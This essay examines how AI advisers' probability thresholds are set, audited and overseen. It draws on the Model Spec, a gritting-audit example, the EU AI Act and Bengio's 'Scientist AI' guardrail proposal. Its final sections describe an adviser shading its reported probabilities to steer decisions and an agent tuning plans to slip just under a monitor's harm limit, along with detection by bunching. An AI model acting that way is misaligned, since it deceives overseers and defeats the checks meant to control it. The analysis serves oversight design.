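OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives a wrong medication dose as an example of a harmful mistake. Its ways to limit such harm include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own informed decisions. It also calls for clarifying questions when the right action depends on what the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

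These principles favour leaving decisions to users, but they don't determine when a model should recommend going to hospital. If the chance of an emergency is 8%, a model could answer "Go now, although it's probably nothing" or "It's probably nothing, but I can't be sure". Both answers express uncertainty, but a worried parent would probably act differently on each. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

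OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its other system instructions, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them even by implication. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline in the February 2025 version, so a request for a one-word answer might lead the model to leave uncertainty out of its advice. The rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice" had developer-level authority, so a developer could change it but a user couldn't.

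Because OpenAI's Model Spec ranks developers' instructions above users', a developer can set the threshold at which the model recommends acting. Suppose an insurer builds a symptom checker and instructs the model to treat a needless hospital visit as just as bad as a missed emergency. The model would then recommend going to the hospital only if the chance of an emergency was above 50%. If a parent asked the checker to be more cautious, the insurer's instruction would take priority. OpenAI's fixed rules against causing physical harm might lead the model to disregard that instruction, but the model could easily accept one that gave missed emergencies somewhat more weight. The Model Spec notes that users may not be aware of developers' instructions, so the parent might never find out why asking for more caution made no difference.

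## Accountability and oversight as AI advisers outperform the people they advise

A parent using the insurer's symptom checker can't discover its threshold, and neither could an investigator who saw only its advice. "Stay at home" might mean that the model estimated a 1% chance of an emergency, or that it estimated a 40% chance and the insurer had set the threshold at 50%. Because the advice combines the probability with the insurer's values, nobody can check the probability or dispute the values. If the checker recorded its probabilities, the investigator could compare a year of them with what happened to the patients. If the insurer published its threshold, a parents' group could argue that it gives too little weight to missed emergencies. With only the advice from many cases, an investigator could estimate the relative weight given to missed emergencies and false alarms, as researchers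 have done for language models, but that wouldn't explain why a particular child stayed at home.

Giving people only a probability can also leave the record incomplete. If a doctor reads "8%" and sends a child home, nobody can tell later what threshold the doctor applied unless the doctor wrote it down.

### An audit of ten nights

Suppose the council's gritting software forecasts the chance of frost every evening, records it, and advises salting if it is 20% or more, a threshold a manager chose years ago. Salting still costs £1,000 and an unsalted frost £10,000, so the threshold should be 10%. After complaints about icy roads, a reviewer examines ten nights and works out the best estimate anyone could have made each evening from the information available then.

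| Night | Forecast | Reviewer's estimate | Engineer salted? | Frost? | Source of the mistake | Expected cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | Yes | Yes | None | £0 |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | No | No | None | £0 |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | No | Yes | Threshold | £500 |
| 4 | 4% | 30% | No | Yes | Forecast | £2,000 |
| 5 | 35% | 35% | No | Yes | Override | £2,500 |
| 6 | 6% | 6% | No | Yes | None | £0 |
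| 7 | 25% | 25% | Yes | No | None | £0 |
| 8 | 12% | 12% | No | No | Threshold | £200 |
| 9 | 8% | 40% | Yes | Yes | None | £0 |
| 10 | 30% | 5% | Yes | No | Forecast | £500 |

Five of the ten decisions were wrong. Faulty sensor readings spoiled the forecasts on nights 4 and 10, the threshold was too high on nights 3 and 8, and on night 5 the engineer ignored good advice. On night 9 the engineer was right to override the software, having seen ice forming in the depot yard. Night 6 was bad luck, because spending £1,000 to avoid an expected loss of £600 would have been a mistake.

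If the log had recorded only verdicts, the reviewer couldn't have told nights 3, 4 and 6 apart. On all three, the software advised against salting, the engineer complied, and the roads froze. But the council should respond to night 3 by changing the threshold, to night 4 by repairing a sensor, and to night 6 by doing nothing. The reviewer would also have counted night 8 as a success.

The threshold caused two of the five mistakes but only £700 of the £5,700 in expected costs, because a badly placed threshold changes only the decisions close to it. But it will cause the same mistakes every winter until somebody changes it.

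An audit like this is possible only if the council keeps the sensor readings as well as the forecasts. A frost after a 4% forecast doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was wrong, and a reviewer who already knows that the roads froze may be too quick to find warning signs that someone should have noticed.

### Who takes the blame now

Residents who skidded on night 4 would probably blame the engineer who left the lorries in the depot. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Such a person takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions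 they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) make a similar argument about doctors in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*. They warn that companies which add clinicians as the final check on an AI system risk turning them into "liability sinks", who absorb the liability for choices that other people made earlier, including the choice of threshold.

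Their team ran simulated consultations in which British clinicians, with actors as patients, decided whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean section. The clinicians used six forms of AI support, ranging from information to firm recommendations. Both the clinicians and the actors believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Their belief is not evidence of how courts would rule, but it could by itself make clinicians defensive or lead them to switch the software off.

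A product's label can add to the problem. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, point out that vendors sell software as "decision support" while busy clinicians use it instead of deciding themselves. If nobody could check the recommendation in the time available, the clinician who signed it will take the blame, even though the signature doesn't show that they made the decision.

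In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the diagnoses when clinics use the software as instructed.

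Under this arrangement, the maker both sets the threshold and bears the liability, which is fairer to a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs. But it could also encourage the maker to set the threshold too low. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software caught 87% of patients with the disease and cleared 91% of those without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it misses about 13 and needlessly refers about 80. A maker that pays for missed cases but not for needless referrals would gain by lowering the threshold and referring hundreds more patients. The trial set minimums for both rates, which limits how far a maker can lower the threshold.

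The arrangement works well when the question is narrow and the next step is cheap and harmless. It would work less well for ovarian surgery, because patients and surgeons disagree about the threshold, and a maker that accepted liability would want to impose its own.

### Rejecting good advice to look competent

Fear of blame can make people follow advice they believe is wrong, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Concern for their reputation can also make them reject advice they should follow. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to identify blurred images. Each worker chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human-resources specialist would review their results, and that the best performers had a better chance of another job at double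 the pay.

The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. When workers knew their switching was visible, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers didn't improve. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI.

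Almog models this as a shift in the confidence level below which a worker switches to the AI's answer. Suppose the AI is right with probability k, and the worker thinks their own answer is right with probability p. To be as accurate as possible, the worker should switch whenever p is below k. If they expect the specialist to penalise switching as heavily as a drop of d in accuracy, they switch only when p is below k − d. With k at 85% and d at 10 percentage points, the threshold is 75%, so a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right.

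The workers had been told that the specialist would judge them on expected accuracy in the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist had been assured of their good records made no difference. Their fear had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate colleagues.

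Labelling images is very different from treating patients, and a freelancer hoping for another $20 job may behave differently from a consultant with a permanent post. Still, the experiment suggests a problem for organisations that count overrides to prove that their staff are exercising judgement, because staff who know about the count have a reason to override good advice. These organisations would do better to check whether the overrides were right, as the reviewer did for nights 5 and 9.

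### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system safely. Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, two competent people must confirm it separately, though the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

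Article 14 therefore gives the overseer power over individual outputs but has no rule about who should set the threshold that produces them. The engineer could have used that power on night 3 to salt the roads at a 15% chance of frost. Nothing in the article would have prompted anyone to ask why the software advised salting only at 20% or above.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that Article 14 makes providers responsible for addressing automation bias, although they control only some of its causes. Providers control the screen design and the instructions, while the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and time pressure. A provider might only display a notice about the bias. It might also encourage overseers to doubt the system too much, because the article warns only against trusting it too much. Almog's workers were too distrustful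 even without such encouragement.

Philosophers and computer scientists have also proposed conditions for effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four: the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the first two reflected in Article 14. A law can guarantee the power to intervene by requiring a stop button, but it can't guarantee that the overseer understands the situation. As the AI improves, more of its remaining errors are ones the overseer would also have made.

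None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the official text that sets these dates.

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
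|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that AI-enabled medical devices stay within the high-risk rules. But the European Commission can limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, for products already covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well. Many details also depend on standards, but by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

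### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can make matters worse. He compared what 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world ask of people with the research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do any of the tasks the policies assign to them. The policies also let governments adopt a faulty or unfair tool and defend it by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

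Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. Green doesn't want governments to remove the person and leave the algorithm in charge.

People sometimes catch an algorithm's errors, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did. Those workers had their own information about the families, so their example is a reason to test oversight in each setting, as Green suggests, rather than assume it works everywhere.

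*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers another reply by defining oversight more broadly than Green, who means a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. Its definition also includes "systemic" oversight, in which developers or managers watch results over weeks and change the system, and "compliance" oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper accepts much of Green's complaint, warning that bad designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The two positions therefore overlap, and both would have someone examine the 20% threshold, which the engineer on duty had no time to do.

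The public would also resist removing people from individual decisions. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which consulted patients and staff across the UK, reports that people consistently stressed that human oversight is important and wanted accountability to remain clear. Those wishes can conflict, since a doctor who approves everything the AI recommends provides visible oversight but makes it harder to see who is accountable.

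### What people add when the AI is more accurate

Suppose an AI system's probabilities are better than any person's in every case. Something close to this has already happened in fact-checking, where Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol does better alone than people do with its help. A person who changes such a system's probability without new information will usually make it worse. But a decision also depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other, and accurate probabilities don't settle that.

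Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe an imaginary 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to wait and monitor the patient, who is worried about bleeding again. Other writers have proposed that the doctor should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues argue that no single one of these is right in general, because the right response depends on what the disagreement is about.

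Suppose treatment lowers the chance of a dangerous clot from 5% to 1% but adds a 6% chance of serious bleeding. It prevents four clots for every six bleeds it causes, so it is worthwhile only if a clot is more than 1.5 times as bad as a bleed. The AI and the doctor could agree on these probabilities and still disagree about treatment if they weigh the two harms differently. Asking the patient might settle the disagreement, but asking a second doctor wouldn't.

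People may also know facts that the system lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that finds a patient fit to go home for physiotherapy. The patient can't walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom. A nurse who knows about the stairs should be able to stop the discharge. In many cases, though, it would be better to give the system the missing fact and ask for a new estimate, because the nurse may misjudge how much the stairs raise the risk of a fall. People will also have fewer missing facts to supply if AI systems learn to ask about things like stairs themselves.

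Authority to decide doesn't depend on being more accurate. A competent patient can refuse treatment even if the refusal is unwise, and a judge's order binds people because the law gives the judge that power. Someone in authority also has to answer for the decision. Pozzi and colleagues connect this to a doctor's ability to explain to the patient the reasons for a treatment. A doctor who can say only that the software recommended it hasn't given a reason the patient can dispute.

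### Approving each case or setting the policy

Authority and values don't require a person to approve every output. Approval can even do harm once the AI is accurate. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. If all errors are equally bad, the review improves decisions only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

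Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors. The table shows how often they can wrongly reverse a correct decision before the review does more harm than good.

| AI's error rate | Limit on wrong reversals, per 10,000 correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 444 |
| 1% | 40 |
| 0.1% | 4 |

If an AI adviser is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors and wrongly reverses 2% of its correct decisions would correct 4 errors in every 1,000 cases and add about 20. As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same will therefore go from reducing the total number of errors to increasing it. That reviewer would also see about 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay alert.

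The alternative is to treat the threshold as a policy. An accountable body, such as a hospital board with patient members or a council committee, would decide in advance how much weight to give each kind of error, and publish those weights with the resulting threshold. Staff would check a random sample of cases, and the body would review the results at fixed times and change the threshold if necessary. It would see far more outcomes than any one member of staff. People who disagree with the policy could also object before it harms them.

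Setting policy in advance also has dangers. A bad threshold affects every road on every night, not just one engineer's shifts. An institution may also choose a threshold that suits itself, as UK police chiefs did with their cut-off for face matches. Publishing the threshold doesn't help much if nobody outside the institution can challenge it. The body that sets the threshold should therefore have to explain each change to an outside authority, and its members should include people harmed by each kind of mistake.

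A fixed threshold won't suit every case either. Green describes the dilemma facing judges, social workers and other officials, who must apply the same rules to everyone while responding to individual circumstances. A workable compromise is to let staff depart from the policy when they have information the system lacks, or when the person affected has different priorities, and to record which reason applied. Staff who disagree with the threshold itself should raise this with the body that set it. If the engineer had done so after night 3, the council could have avoided repeating the mistake on night 8.

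### How an adviser could shade its probabilities

Publishing a threshold creates a new risk, because an adviser that has a stake in the outcome can then adjust its probabilities to produce a particular decision. Suppose a developer rewards gritting software for preventing accidents as well as for accurate forecasts, but doesn't penalize it for using salt. The council now salts the road when the reported probability reaches 10%. When the software's best estimate is 8%, it can get the road salted by reporting 10%. If it does this regularly, it has in effect lowered the council's threshold to 8% without the council's knowledge.

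Accuracy scores do little to prevent an adviser from slightly overstating a risk. Under the Brier score, reporting q when the true chance is p raises the expected penalty by (q − p)². If the true chance of an accident is 8%, reporting 10% adds only 0.0004, which even a small reward for preventing accidents could outweigh.

The shading would show up in the number of forecasts at each percentage. Suppose an honest forecaster would give each whole percentage from 6% to 14% on 100 nights over several winters, but the software reports every 8% and 9% as 10%. This produces the following record.

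| Reported chance | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Software that shades | 100 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

Checking the forecasts against the weather would probably miss this. Frost would occur on about 27 of the 300 nights with a 10% forecast instead of the expected 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. An auditor would need more than 3,000 such forecasts to detect it reliably. But counting how often each probability was forecast would clearly show the gap at 8% and 9% and the excess at 10%. Economists call this pattern *bunching* and use it to find taxpayers who report incomes just below the level at which a higher tax rate begins.

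Forecasts may bunch at 10% simply because it is a round number. The council could test this by moving its threshold to 13% for a while. If the forecasts then bunch at 13%, rounding can't explain it. The software could avoid bunching by raising all its forecasts by two points, but that would be easier to detect from outcomes, because it would predict 108 frosts across all 900 nights when about 90 came. The council could also make shading harder by hiding the threshold from the software, although a system that sees which nights the council salts could eventually infer the threshold.

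The test needs many similar decisions. It could show within a few winters whether road-gritting software was skewing its forecasts, but not whether an adviser had skewed a one-off forecast about a war or a pandemic.

### An adviser with no stake in the decision

For decisions like those, it would be better if the adviser had no reason to slant its forecasts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors propose such a system, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. Most AI companies are instead building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio and his co-authors fear that very capable agents could deceive people or resist control to achieve their goals.

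One part of the proposed system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect all of them, so that the system doesn't become overconfident in one. For example, if half the weight falls on theories in which an action is harmless and half on theories in which it has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, the estimated chance of disaster is 2%.

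The system could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people.

Choosing the limit would be difficult because small risks add up. Suppose people tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm from each action. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each just within that limit, would cause serious harm about once every ten days. People would therefore have to set a limit for the agent's work as a whole and then divide it among the actions.

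They would also have to define harm. A guardrail that counts deaths but not lost savings would allow an action that wipes out the savings of thousands of people, no matter how accurate the guardrail's probabilities were. Choosing whether a risk score should predict arrests or crimes raises the same problem, but here the list of possible events is much longer.

Another objection is that nobody can check the calibration of probabilities for disasters that have never happened. A run of 3,000 harmless actions supports 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million harmless actions, and the next action might still be of a kind not yet tried. Averaging over many theories should make the system more cautious in unfamiliar situations, but only if at least one of its theories includes the danger.

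Critics of similar proposals have long argued that companies will build agents anyway, because agents will be more useful than systems that only answer questions. The guardrail partly addresses this objection, since companies could keep their agents and add the check. But it doesn't prevent someone from turning a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Preventing that would require controls on who can use the system and for what.

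A system without goals is also hard to build. Training might produce hidden goals that its developers didn't intend, and even an honest prediction can change what people do. An agent that the Scientist AI supervises might also learn the limit and revise a risky plan until the estimated harm falls just below it, by finding whatever the Scientist AI tends to underestimate. The people who set the limit should therefore check whether approved actions bunch just under it as well. Bunching could mean that the agent has learned to plan safely or to get past the check, and they would have to examine the actions to find out which.
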